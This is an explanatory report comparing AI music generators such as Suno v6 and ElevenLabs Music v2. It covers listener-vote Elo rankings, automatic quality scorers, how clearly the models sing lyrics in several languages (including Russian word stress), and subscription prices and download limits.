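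The idea isn't unique to ElevenLabs. One of Google's sample prompts when it renamed Flow Music was to extend a lo-fi piano intro into "a massive dubstep drop". Suno users could try something similar with v5 by highlighting the middle of an opera track in the Song Editor and asking for heavy metal.

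## How listeners and automatic tests rate the singing and the sound

Listeners have cast thousands of blind votes on songs by Suno's and ElevenLabs' models, though nobody asked them about sudden changes of genre. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, collects the most useful votes. On its leaderboard for songs with vocals, Suno v6 is well ahead of Music v2, which is level with Music v1.

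### From votes to Elo scores

In a blind pairwise vote, a listener hears two tracks that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one. The models' names stay hidden until after the vote.

A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns these votes into ratings. It gives each model a strength, s, and assumes that model A beats model B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

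Software then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. If A won 30 of 40 votes against B and there were no other models, A's strength would be three times B's. Elo scores, which come from chess, put the strengths on a logarithmic scale. With R = 400 log₁₀ s plus a constant, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model three times as strong as another therefore scores 191 points higher. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 200-point lead means winning 76%. Only the gaps between scores matter, because the constant is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis calls its scale Elo-like but doesn't state the factor of 400, so converting its scores to percentages means assuming it uses the usual factor.

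The method can rate two models that have rarely been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models. It assumes a single ranking fits all listeners. If rap fans and orchestral fans rank the models in opposite orders, the overall score averages their preferences, so ratings for single genres are also worth checking. Artificial Analysis publishes those once a genre has enough votes.

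### Suno v6 and Music v2 on songs with vocals

Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company sets up the votes. The prompts come from a curated set covering many styles and from user submissions that staff reviewed. Each model writes its own lyrics and makes one track per prompt, about three minutes long or as close to that as it can. Because the louder of two recordings often seems better, the company adjusts every track towards the same average loudness, without compression or other processing. It then converts the tracks to the same MP3 format.

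The voters are "validated private evaluators", but the company doesn't explain in its methodology who they are or how it validated them. They must listen to at least ten seconds of each track. The public can still vote on the website, but those votes no longer count. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard* still relied on crowdsourced votes and required only five seconds of listening.

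The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* as of 3 November 2026. MiniMax Music 3.0 is fixed at 1000 as the reference point, and every other score has a 95% interval of ±18 points. The last column applies the Elo formula.

| Model | Elo score | Expected share of votes won against Music v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 69% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 68% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 64% |
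| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 59% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 57% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 57% |
| Music v2.5 | 1016 | 52% |
| Music v2 | 1002 | – |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 50% |
| Music v1 | 999 | 50% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 49% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 48% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 45% |

Each model has between 3,037 and 3,337 samples. If a sample is one appearance in a vote, the table rests on roughly 20,800 votes.

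Suno v6's lead over Music v2 is far too large to be chance. Even if v6's true score were at the bottom of its interval and Music v2's at the top, v6 would still win about 65% of the time. Music v2.5 does only slightly better than Music v2, losing to v6 in about 68% of votes. Still, v6's 69% win rate against Music v2 means that listeners would prefer Music v2's track almost a third of the time, so someone who tries one prompt on each service could easily conclude that Music v2 is better.

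Suno's free model, v6-mini, does almost as well as its flagship and ranks above every other company's models on this leaderboard. This supports Shulman's claim that no other free model is better, although the leaderboard doesn't include Udio.

Music v2 is only three points ahead of ElevenLabs' own Music v1, which corresponds to winning 50.4% of votes, and their intervals overlap almost completely. If the true difference were three points, hardly any user would notice it, and establishing it would take around 50,000 votes between the two models. Music v2.5 is 14 points ahead of Music v2, and those intervals overlap too.

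Listeners don't prefer Music v2's songs to Music v1's, so these results don't suggest the "better vocals, instrumentation, and arrangement across every genre" that ElevenLabs promised. A large improvement of that kind should have shown up in the votes. People judged whole tracks, including lyrics that the model wrote itself, so the vocals could still be better. Music v2 could also be better at something narrower, such as the fast rap and dense lyrics that ElevenLabs mentioned.

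### Music v2 against Suno v5

The November vocal leaderboard does not include Suno v5, the model that the launch coverage compared with Music v2. Both models appear in an earlier ranking of music without singing, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*. On 23 September 2026, Suno v5 scored 1137 and Music v2 scored 1050, each with an interval of ±14 points. The 87-point gap means that listeners would prefer v5 in about 62% of comparisons.

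Suno v5.5 scored higher still, at 1171, which means it would win about 67% of votes against Music v2. Mureka V9 ranked first with 1177, but its lead over v5.5 was well within the margin of error. Music v2's score was closer to Suno v4.5's 1065 than to v5's. Neither Suno v6 nor Music v2.5 was on the list yet. Newer models don't always score higher than older ones. Lyria 3.5 scored 1085, slightly below Lyria 3 Pro's 1102.

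This leaderboard supports ElevenLabs' claim of progress much more strongly. Music v1 scored 1002, 48 points below Music v2, so Music v2 would win about 57% of their comparisons. The intervals don't overlap, even though Music v1 had only 697 samples. Music v2 therefore seems to be a real improvement for instrumental music, and a video producer who needs background tracks would probably benefit from it.

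Better instruments didn't raise the scores of songs with vocals, which is a little puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that the public voted in the September ranking. Listeners may also pay most attention to the voice and words when a track has them, so small improvements in the backing would hardly affect their votes. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. The scores also can't be compared across the two leaderboards, because the September one used a different reference point, Google's older Lyria 2.

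### What the votes leave out

The votes don't record why a listener preferred a track. Every model on the vocal leaderboard has to write its own lyrics, so part of Suno v6's lead might come from its lyrics. A songwriter who brings finished lyrics won't benefit from that part. The scores also don't separate the singer's tone from the tune or the mix.

Voters may hear only ten seconds of each song, which is less than 6% of a three-minute track and can end before the singing starts if the introduction is long. They can listen for longer, but no track is much longer than three minutes, so the votes don't measure how well a model keeps a long song coherent.

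They are also a poor measure of how well a model fits a brief. Users' prompts are 25 to 200 characters long, or about two sentences at most. An advertising agency might need exactly 30 seconds of music that leaves room for a voiceover and peaks when the product appears, and a track can win a vote without meeting any of those requirements. The test also leaves out choosing between takes and editing, though editing may matter more to a working musician than the first result does.

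None of this makes the ranking wrong. It is good evidence about which model's first attempt, from a short prompt, people tend to like.

### Music Arena, the academic platform

Artificial Analysis calls its voting site the Music Arena. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Georgia Tech, Sony AI and LMArena, a company that ranks chatbots by public vote, gave a separate platform the same name. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) explains that visitors to this second platform type their own prompt, hear two tracks and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. A forced choice would hide those last two opinions. A language model checks whether the prompt calls for singing or a particular duration, then sends it to generators that can meet those requirements.

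To reduce bias, the site delivers both tracks at the same time, so that a fast model gains no advantage, and hides their lengths. It also requires voters to hear at least four seconds of each track and records when they press play and pause. The researchers plan to publish the votes and listening data every month so that outsiders can check the ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes its method and its totals.

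*Music Arena* (Chiang, Saito and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for a conference panel, reports that voters' median listening time is three times as long for the first track as for the second. Many voters apparently form an impression of one track and then check the other only briefly. If a site shuffles the order, this shouldn't favour either model, but voters still miss much of one song.

Music Arena can't yet help people choose between Suno and ElevenLabs. Its launch list included neither company. The models that could generate vocals were SongGen, ACE-Step and Riffusion's FUZZ, and the rest made only instrumental music. When Kim and colleagues published the design, they had too few votes for a leaderboard.

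### WildSongBench and its automatic score

Software can rate thousands of songs in the time a panel needs to hear a few. The researchers behind YuE2, the open model that writes a score before the audio, built an automatic test called WildSongBench. It has 192 real user requests in 15 genre groups, with 94 labelled as Chinese and 98 as English. Unlike Artificial Analysis, the researchers give every model the lyrics. They tested 17 settings: five Suno models, eight publicly released systems, MiniMax Music 2.6, Mureka 9, and YuE2 with two ways of choosing its songs. They tested no model from ElevenLabs, Google or Udio, so WildSongBench provides no direct evidence about Music v2.

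The main score comes from a neural network that predicts expert ratings. For *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 songs, 12,000 of them from Suno v4, v4.5 and v5 and the rest from three open models and professional recordings. They tested 29 people with a musical background and kept the ten whose ratings best matched those of four senior experts and best separated good models from poor ones. At least three annotators rated each song from 1 to 10 on vocals, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and overall musicality. After discarding unreliable ratings, the team trained the network on 95% of the remaining 11,717 songs. A new song's SongBench score is the average of the network's seven predicted ratings, so vocals count for one seventh of it.

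YuE2 reaches 6.96 on this scale, ahead of Mureka 9 at 6.94, Suno v5 at 6.87 and Suno v6 at 6.56. But that figure has a large advantage built into it. For most systems, the researchers generated two songs per prompt and kept the one with fewer errors in the sung words. For the 6.96, they let YuE2 generate eight songs and chose among them as follows:

1. They removed any song that another candidate beat on predicted musicality, fit to the prompt and accuracy of the words taken together.
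2. They kept the songs within 0.10 of the highest remaining musicality prediction.
3. Of those, they kept the songs within 0.10 of the best score for fit to the prompt.
4. They picked the one with the fewest errors in the words.

The musicality prediction in step 2 is one of the seven numbers in the final average, so choosing songs by it raises the average even when the songs are no better. Suppose eight songs are equally good and the network's predictions vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest prediction will on average be about 0.28 above the true level. Some of YuE2's gain may be real, since a user can also generate eight songs and keep the best, but then Suno should get eight attempts too. With two attempts, YuE2 scores 6.73, which is below Suno v5.

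The listening tests confirm that the extra attempts raised the automatic score more than they improved the songs. In *YuE2*, 62 paid experts compared the model's songs with those of six commercial systems. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred YuE2 in 48.0% of cases when it had two attempts and 48.4% when it had eight. On average, their preference barely changed, although the automatic score rose by 0.23.

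### Why v5 can score above v6

Suno v6 scores lower than both v5 and v4.5 on the automatic measure, but expert listeners disagree. They heard at least 30 seconds of each song without knowing which system had made it, and hidden checks were used to identify those who answered carelessly. The next table shows their overall preferences when each system was compared with YuE2 given eight attempts, with ties making up the rest.

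| System | SongBench score | Experts preferring this system | Experts preferring YuE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 43.1% | 41.1% |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 39.9% | 40.4% |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 47.5% | 35.9% |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.70 | 30.5% | 57.3% |
| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 59.3% | 31.6% |
| Suno v6-wild | 6.42 | 45.0% | 39.9% |

The automatic ranking bears little relation to the experts' ranking. Suno v6 is second from last by the automatic score but first by a clear margin with the experts. The researchers treat the listening test as their primary evidence, even though v6 beat their own model in it. Artificial Analysis' voters agree with the experts about v6. By the Elo formula, they would prefer it to Mureka V9 in about 61% of votes, although Mureka 9 is almost 0.4 points ahead on SongBench.

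Part of the explanation may be that the network was trained on older songs. Its Suno examples stop at v5, so if v6 has a different kind of voice or mix, the network has no expert ratings of it to learn from. Researchers know that songs from new systems are hard for such scorers to rate. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), a competition that ranked automatic scorers rather than music generators, included a "Hard" test with songs from six systems missing from the training data, including ElevenLabs.

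The network is also weak at fine distinctions. In a test by Wu and colleagues, its choice of the better of two Suno songs matched the experts' choice 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The match rose to 86% when one song came from Suno and the other from LeVo, a weaker open model. Averaging over 192 songs removes random errors but not a consistent bias. In a test on generators outside the training data, the network's musicality predictions differed from the experts' ratings by 0.74 for single songs, and by 0.71 even after averaging each system's songs. Most of that error is probably an offset common to all the systems, since the network ranked them much as the experts did. Even so, v5 leads v6 by only 0.34 on musicality, and a fairly small bias against v6's sound could produce that lead.

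The network's average may also not reflect what people care about. The experts rated v6 and the eight-attempt YuE2 almost equally for audio quality, but strongly preferred v6 for musicality. On vocals alone, 49% favoured v6 and 33% favoured YuE2, a smaller lead than v6 had overall. An average that counts mixing as heavily as musicality could easily underrate a song whose main strength is its tune.

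*SongEval* (Yao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second automatic scorer, also places v5 slightly above v6, at 4.36 against 4.31. This is weak confirmation because both scorers use the same underlying audio model, MuQ. SongEval also has trouble separating good systems. Wu and colleagues found that it gave Suno v4.5 and v5 practically the same score. Developers can also train towards a high SongEval score. The open model HeartMuLa, whose developers used SongEval to select training data, has the highest SongEval score of all 17 settings on WildSongBench, at 4.55, but it is well behind every Suno model on SongBench.

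The automatic tests do better with narrower questions, such as whether a song follows its prompt. WildSongBench uses Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process audio, to give each requested feature a weight w and a match score m, both from 0 to 5. The song's score is the weighted average, Σwm / Σw. If jazz is the main request (weight 5) and a slow tempo is a minor one (weight 1), a fast jazz song with match scores of 5 and 0 gets 25 / 6, or about 4.2. Suno v6 averages 4.63 and v5 4.59. This is consistent with Suno's claim that v6 follows instructions more precisely, but the difference is tiny.

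### A rough estimate for the singing

No direct result compares Suno v5 with Music v2 on songs with vocals, but the expert test allows a rough estimate. With ties split equally, Suno v6 beat YuE2's eight-attempt songs in about 64% of judgements, equivalent to a 99-point Elo lead, while v5 was almost exactly level with them. That would put v6 around 100 points above v5. Artificial Analysis rates v6 as 142 points above Music v2, so v5 would be about 41 points ahead of Music v2 and would win 56% of votes.

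The margins of error in the three comparisons add up to about 80 points either way, so the true figure could be from 44% to 67%. The two tests also used different listeners and prompts, and only one supplied the lyrics. On songs with vocals, v5 was probably somewhat better than Music v2, but a tie is quite possible. The evidence for v5's lead in instrumental music is much stronger.

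## Which languages the generators can sing in

A model that sings clearly in English may still garble Russian, and overall ratings of its vocals may not reveal this. ElevenLabs doesn't name Russian among the languages Music v2 supports. The most detailed multilingual test of sung lyrics includes Suno v5, but it doesn't cover Russian or any ElevenLabs model.

### From spelling to singing

A singer first has to turn letters into sounds. Russian spelling is fairly regular once the reader knows which syllable to stress, but ordinary Russian text doesn't mark it. The word замок means "castle" with the stress on the first syllable (за́мок) and "lock" with the stress on the second (замо́к). The vowels change too, because Russians pronounce о clearly only when it is stressed. The word for "castle" sounds roughly like "ZA-muk" and the word for "lock" like "za-MOK".

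A dictionary with one stress per word wouldn't be enough, since the stress can move between forms of the same word. For example, ру́ки means "hands" and руки́ means "of a hand". Russian writers also tend to leave the dots off the letter ё, so все can mean "everyone" or "everything". In both cases the reader has to work out the pronunciation from the rest of the sentence.

The melody then has to match the stress of the words, because listeners expect stressed syllables on strong beats or long notes. The Russian word замок means "castle" when stressed on the first syllable and "lock" when stressed on the second. If the tune holds the first syllable on the downbeat and hurries through the second, listeners may hear "castle" in a song about a lock.

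The number of syllables also matters. "I love you" has three, while the Russian "Я тебя люблю" (ya te-BYA lyu-BLYU) has five, with the main stresses on the third and fifth. A tune written for the English line would need two more notes, and its strong beats might fall on the wrong syllables.

Some speech synthesizers convert text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, before they generate audio. A song model can skip this step. *HeartMuLa* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that receives the lyrics as ordinary text tokens, along with section labels such as "verse" and "chorus", and learns pronunciation from about 100,000 hours of training audio. Nothing in this design indicates where the stress falls. The Russian word замок means "castle" or "lock" depending on the stress, so to sing it correctly the model would need to have learned from enough Russian songs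 that use the word in both senses.

Languages with fewer usable recordings are therefore at a disadvantage, and data cleaning can make this worse. Xie and colleagues used a speech recogniser to remove songs whose words didn't match the lyrics supplied with them. If a recogniser is poor at a language, this kind of filter may also remove songs in that language whose lyrics do match. The researchers also trained their model on three collections of recorded speech, all in English.

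Models that transcribe singing have also struggled with Russian. *MARBLE* (2023), a benchmark for models that analyse music, attributed poor transcription of Russian lyrics to insufficient training data. That finding is three years old and concerns research models, so it's weak evidence about Suno or ElevenLabs, which may have trained on far more Russian music.

### Which languages the makers name

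In May, ElevenLabs referred to "a growing list of supported languages" for Music v2 but did not publish the list. Its June documentation listed English, Spanish, German and Japanese "and more", and its help page *What is Eleven Music?* lists the same four. The company's Music v2 FAQ adds French and ends with "many more".

The range is wider than these five. Two sample songs on ElevenLabs' product page are tagged "Multilingual" and have titles partly in Italian and partly in Portuguese. Music v2 may well sing in Russian too, but ElevenLabs doesn't name Russian among the supported languages. The company claims on the same page that lyrics and vocals "sound native" in the user's language, but gives no test results for any language.

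Google's *A new way to express yourself* announced Lyria 3 in the Gemini app in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese, with plans to add more. *Gemini's Music Generator* describes these as the languages available for lyrics. Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026) listed the same eight languages for Lyria 3 Pro in April.

According to Google's developer guide, Lyria 3.5 writes lyrics in the language of the prompt and adapts its pronunciation to match. A Russian prompt should in principle produce Russian lyrics, but the guide doesn't list supported languages and its only example is French. Google also promised "improved pronunciation" when it launched the model in July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*, though the quoted claim doesn't specify a language.

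It is harder to establish which languages Suno can sing in. Shulman doesn't mention languages in the announcement of v6. Suno's App Store listing includes ten languages, among them Russian, but these are the languages of the app's interface. The list is a poor guide to singing because it omits Chinese, which Suno v5 can sing in.

| Maker and model | Languages the maker names for its music | Russian named? |
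|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Music v2 | English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, "many more" | No |
| Google, Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro | English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese | No |
| Google, Lyria 3.5 | No list in the developer guide | No |
| Suno, v6 | None in the announcement; help centre not checked | Not in the announcement |
| MiniMax | Not checked | Not checked |
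| Mureka | Not checked | Not checked |

At least one smaller service, the AI music platform Tunee, does list Russian among the ten languages in which it can process requests. Understanding a request in Russian is easier than singing in Russian, so the listing doesn't guarantee good pronunciation.

### How researchers measure whether the words are clear

The usual method is to run a speech recogniser on the generated song and compare its transcript with the lyrics. The word error rate is:

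WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser transcribed incorrectly, D is the number missing from the transcript, I is the number added, and N is the number of words in the lyrics. Suppose the ten-word lyric "the old castle sleeps above the cold and quiet river" is transcribed as "the old castle sleep above the cold quiet river now". The transcript has "sleep" instead of "sleeps", omits "and" and adds "now", so the rate is 3 / 10, or 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the transcript has enough extra words.

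Xie and colleagues count errors in phonemes instead of words, so small slips matter less. Singing "sleep" for "sleeps" gets a whole word wrong but misses only one of its five sounds.

The recogniser's own mistakes affect both figures. Singing is hard to transcribe because instruments cover some of the consonants and singers hold vowels much longer than speakers do. Using software to separate the voice from the backing first helps. Xie and colleagues did this and then used HeartTranscriptor, a version of the speech recogniser Whisper that they had trained further on about 7,000 hours of music. It still got 19% of words wrong on short clips of English singing, compared with 22% for the Whisper model they started from. On full-length English songs, HeartTranscriptor's error rate was 28%.

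A recogniser can also make singing seem clearer than it is. It guesses unclear words from patterns in the language, so it may write down the right word after hearing a mangled one. When the same recogniser transcribes two generators singing the same lyrics, some of these errors should cancel out, so the gap between the generators is more informative than either figure alone.

Compressing and restoring audio also makes the words less clear. Xie and colleagues passed existing recordings through several compression systems. HeartTranscriptor's word error rate was 14% on the originals, 26% after HeartMuLa's own system had compressed and restored them, and between 27% and 91% with other systems. They also generated one set of tokens from English lyrics and turned it into sound with decoders from three stages of training. The phoneme error rate ranged from 10.0% to 12.6%, depending on the decoder.

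### Results in five languages

Xie and colleagues' benchmark, HeartBeats, has lyrics for 30 English songs, 20 Chinese songs and 10 each in Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Each system received the lyrics and a description of the style. The table gives phoneme error rates (lower is better) for HeartMuLa, five commercial models and ACE-Step, the open predecessor of ACE-Step 1.5.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Spanish |
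|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartMuLa | 9% | 12% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| MiniMax Music 2.0 | 13% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| Suno v5 | 13% | 23% | 35% | 38% | 15% |
| Suno v4.5 | 14% | 24% | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| ACE-Step | 21% | 24% | 33% | 38% | 21% |
| Udio v1.5 | 25% | 50% | 37% | 57% | 37% |
| Mureka V7.6 | 28% | 29% | 30% | 49% | 24% |

Suno v5 and every other commercial model in the test seem to have had trouble with Korean words. Suno v5's error rate was almost three times as high in Korean as in English. The recogniser probably isn't the main reason, because it got only about 10% of characters wrong on clips of Korean singing and found far fewer errors in HeartMuLa's Korean songs than in Suno's.

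The errors hardly affected Suno's score for musical quality. Suno v5 averaged 4.54 in both English and Korean on SongEval, an automatic scorer. A listener who doesn't know Korean might not notice the errors either, so general praise for a model's vocals may not be a reliable guide when choosing one for another language.

MiniMax's model matched Suno v5 in English and made fewer errors in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Its lead in Spanish is only three percentage points, however, and ten songs are too few to establish it, because a couple of failures can change the average a lot. If eight songs had an error rate of 15% and the other two were completely unintelligible, the average would be 32%, about the same as Suno v4.5's result in Spanish.

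HeartMuLa's lead needs the most caution. The researchers claim the lowest error rate in every language, but MiniMax is slightly ahead in their Spanish figures. They also judged the songs with their own recogniser, after training the song model to do well on the same kind of measure. For part of that training, the model made four versions of each song, and the researchers used the one with the lowest phoneme error rate as a good example and the one with the highest as a bad one, provided the two were more than ten percentage points apart. In a separate trial, this training alone cut the English error rate from 10.0% to 6.8%. Some of that improvement is probably clearer singing, and some may be singing that suits this particular recogniser. None of this favours one commercial model over another, so the comparison between Suno and MiniMax is more trustworthy.

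Nine people rated English and Chinese songs on qualities including how well the words matched the music in meaning and rhythm. On this measure, Suno v4.5 averaged 77 and HeartMuLa 71, with margins of error that overlap slightly, even though HeartMuLa made fewer phoneme errors in both languages, as measured by the recogniser.

The paper dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover Suno v6 or the newer models from MiniMax and Mureka.

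### Russian lyrics

None of the tests cited so far compares Music v2 with Suno in Russian. HeartBeats and WildSongBench include neither Russian songs nor ElevenLabs models. Russian-speaking reviewers may have tried both services with the same lyrics, and a careful comparison of that kind would be more useful than the makers' lists. Suno's results in other languages are a weak guide to its Russian, because its error rate ranges from 13% in English to 38% in Korean.

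An automatic benchmark that included Russian songs would still miss some stress errors. Suppose a lyric is about a castle (за́мок) and the model sings замо́к, which means "lock". A speech recogniser would normally write замок, as in the lyrics, so the word error rate would be zero. A phoneme error rate calculated from the transcript would probably miss the mistake too, because the spelling is the same. To catch it, the benchmark needs a Russian speaker to listen for the stress or software that detects it in the audio.

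Users who write Russian lyrics can reduce the risk of misplaced stress. The simplest precaution is to avoid words whose meaning depends on stress, such as by replacing за́мок with кре́пость ("fortress"). They can also rearrange a line so that the stressed syllables fall at regular intervals, which makes it easier to set to music. Writing ё with its dots distinguishes it from е. An accent mark over the stressed vowel might help too, but a model trained on few such marks could ignore them or mispronounce the word.

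Jack Righteous' *Suno v5 Multilingual & English Pronunciation Guide* recommends keeping lines short, using one language per section and stating explicitly which language to use. It also suggests trying a different voice when one keeps mispronouncing a word, because voices can pronounce the same text differently.

If a word is still sung with the wrong stress, the user can regenerate that section, but the new take may repeat the mistake because the spelling that caused it hasn't changed. Replacing the word is usually more reliable.

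## What each service costs and what it gives away free

Regenerating a line to fix the vocals uses part of a monthly allowance or adds to the bill, so the price of a finished song depends on how many attempts the user discards as well as on what the service charges. ElevenMusic Pro and Suno Pro both cost about $10 a month, but ElevenMusic now allows 400 downloads and Suno allows 20.

### Three ways of charging

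Most people pay for a monthly plan with an allowance, usually in credits, and each song uses some of it. On Udio's free tier, one credit covers 30 seconds of music, according to Sacra's *Udio credits align consumption and costs*. Udio runs its model on its own servers, and credits stop heavy users on a flat fee from running up unlimited computing costs. Some plans also limit downloads. These limits control how many songs leave the service and have little to do with computing costs, because sending a file costs the company almost nothing.

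Developers usually pay for each minute of audio they generate through an API. They have no allowance that could go unused, but they pay as much for a failed attempt as for a good one.

Open-weight models have no charge per song. The user pays a lot upfront for a suitable graphics card, then almost nothing per song for electricity.

### ElevenLabs' prices

ElevenLabs cut its music prices when it launched Music v2, by up to 50% on ElevenAPI and up to 40% for ElevenCreative customers who sign up online without a negotiated contract. The cuts also applied to Music v1. The Decoder reported an API price of $0.15 a minute, or $0.45 for a three-minute song. If that price included the full 50% cut, the song previously cost $0.90.

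ElevenMusic has its own subscription. In May, Pro cost $9.99 a month, or $7.99 a month when billed annually, according to the website AI Musicpreneur. Free users could generate five tracks a day, with one variation of each. Pro subscribers could generate 400 tracks a month, with up to four variations of each, but could download only ten high-quality WAV files a month, according to ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*

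Pro still cost $9.99 a month in November, but the download allowances were much larger. With Music v2.5, Mulliner announced five lossless downloads a day for free users and 400 a month for Pro. A lossless file keeps the detail that an MP3 discards. A free user can now download 150 songs in a 30-day month, 15 times as many WAV files as a paying subscriber could get in June. ElevenMusic blocks downloads of tracks that reference another artist's song.

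ElevenCreative uses the credits in a general ElevenLabs plan, which also pay for speech and other tools. Magic Hour's *ElevenLabs pricing (2027)* lists these prices and allowances from ElevenLabs' pricing page on 25 September 2026:

| ElevenLabs plan | Monthly price | Monthly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10,000 |
| Starter | $6 | 30,000 |
| Creator | $22 | 121,000 |
| Pro | $99 | 600,000 |
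| Scale | $299 | 1,800,000 |
| Business | $990 | 6,000,000 |

The largest plan gives only about a fifth more credits per dollar than the smallest paid one. It's hard to estimate how many songs a plan covers because, as Magic Hour warns, no single rate converts credits into minutes of audio. As a rough guide, in August 2025 ElevenLabs allowed Starter customers 30 minutes of Music v1 a month, and free users 11 minutes with no downloads. Even if the May price cut raised Starter's 30 minutes to 50, the plan would cover only about 17 three-minute songs. ElevenMusic Pro is much better value for someone who only wants songs.

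### Suno's plans before and after v6

Suno has changed its plans since May, but not its prices. The table gives the prices for monthly billing. Annual billing lowers Pro to $8 a month, Premier to $24 and Platinum to $100.

| Suno plan | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | v4.5-all, 50 credits a day | v6-mini, 50 credits a day, no monthly downloads |
| Pro, $10 | v5.5, 2,500 credits a month | v6 and v6-wild, 2,500 credits and 20 downloads a month |
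| Premier, $30 | v5.5, 10,000 credits a month, Suno Studio | v6 and v6-wild, 10,000 credits and 60 downloads a month, Suno Studio |
| Platinum, $120 | Not yet on sale | 15,000 credits and 120 downloads a month, Suno Studio |

A Suno song uses about five credits, so 50 credits make about ten songs. Unused plan credits expire daily on Free and monthly on Pro and Premier. According to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*, subscribers who run out early get 50 credits a day until the month ends. They can also buy more.

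Suno's free users couldn't generate songs with v5 in May. Both in April and just after the launch of Music v2, Suno gave them v4.5-all and kept v5.5 for subscribers. ElevenLabs announced Music v2 for ElevenMusic without restricting it to Pro. People who didn't intend to pay were therefore choosing between Music v2 and v4.5-all, so the launch coverage's comparison with v5 didn't apply to them. On Artificial Analysis' instrumental ranking, Music v2 was close to v4.5.

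Among the free models, v6-mini has since overtaken Music v2.5 and is now well ahead in blind votes on songs with vocals, but its free users can download hardly any songs.

This is because of the limits that Suno announced on 10 August, in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), and introduced on 3 September. Free users got seven trial downloads for the lifetime of the account. New users may no longer get even that. Mubert, a competing music generator, used Suno's help pages from mid-October to report in *Suno Download Limits* (2026) that accounts opened since 3 September get only occasional trial downloads.

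According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song and its stems count as one download, however many formats the user saves the song in. Unused downloads don't carry over to the next month. The limits also cover songs from before September, so a Pro subscriber with 400 old songs would need 20 months to download them all. Suno told people who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads that they could cancel. Listening and sharing links within Suno remain unlimited on every plan.

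Suno says its download limits make it harder to export music in bulk. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* traces them to the November 2025 announcement of Suno's settlement with Warner, which also ruled out downloads of songs made on the free tier.

Subscribers can buy extra downloads. Roo Knows, a newsletter whose publisher also sells Suno prompts, gives the price as $2.99 each with no discount for packs. Mubert could find no official price in October, so this figure needs some caution. If it's right, Premier becomes cheaper than Pro for anyone who downloads at least 27 songs a month:

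$10 + 7 × $2.99 = $30.93

Premier subscribers also have a way around the limit, because downloads from Suno Studio don't count towards it.

Suno launched Platinum in November together with Visuals, a tool that makes video clips for songs. *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips* (Hans, 2026) reports that the plan includes 20,000 credits for Visuals, which would cost $99.99 separately. Someone who would buy those credits anyway pays only about $20 a month for the music part of the plan. For everyone else, Platinum costs four times as much as Premier for only twice the downloads.

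### Prices of the other services

Udio and Stable Audio have starting prices similar to Suno's. This comes from a price comparison, Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026), so the prices are worth checking before buying.

| Service | Date | Lowest paid price | Free plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | November 2026 | $10, billing period not given | Yes |
| Stable Audio | November 2026 | $12 a month | Yes |
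| Google, Lyria 3.5 and Flow Music | December 2026 | No confirmed price | No confirmed allowance |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | December 2026 | No confirmed price | No confirmed allowance |

Udio's price is less attractive because the company switched off downloads on every plan in October 2025, after settling with Universal. It then gave users one 48-hour window to save their old songs. Anyone who needs a file for a video or podcast should check that downloads are available before paying.

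### Twenty finished songs a month

Suppose a hobbyist wants 20 songs a month that are good enough to keep. If they keep one song in five, they need 100 attempts. The general rule is:

attempts needed = finished songs ÷ share of attempts kept

The next table shows how many attempts each plan allows per finished song over 30 days. It assumes ElevenMusic's generation allowances from June still apply, because Mulliner announced new limits only for downloads.

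| Plan | Monthly cost | Attempts per finished song | Can the user download all 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | $0 | 7.5 | Yes |
| ElevenMusic Pro | $9.99 | 20 | Yes |
| Suno Free | $0 | 15 | No |
| Suno Pro | $10 | 25 | Yes, exactly 20 |
| Suno Premier | $30 | 100 | Yes |

If this hobbyist keeps one song in every five they generate, ElevenMusic Free is enough. It is $10 a month cheaper than the next cheapest choice, provided they like its songs as much as Suno's and generate them a few at a time. The free allowance is daily, so someone who makes music only at weekends would get about 40 attempts, or two per finished song, and would probably need to pay.

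Suno Free allows twice as many attempts, and listeners rate its model more highly. It's better for a hobbyist who is happy to keep the songs on Suno and send friends a link. In May, before the download limits, it would also have suited someone who wanted the files for personal use.

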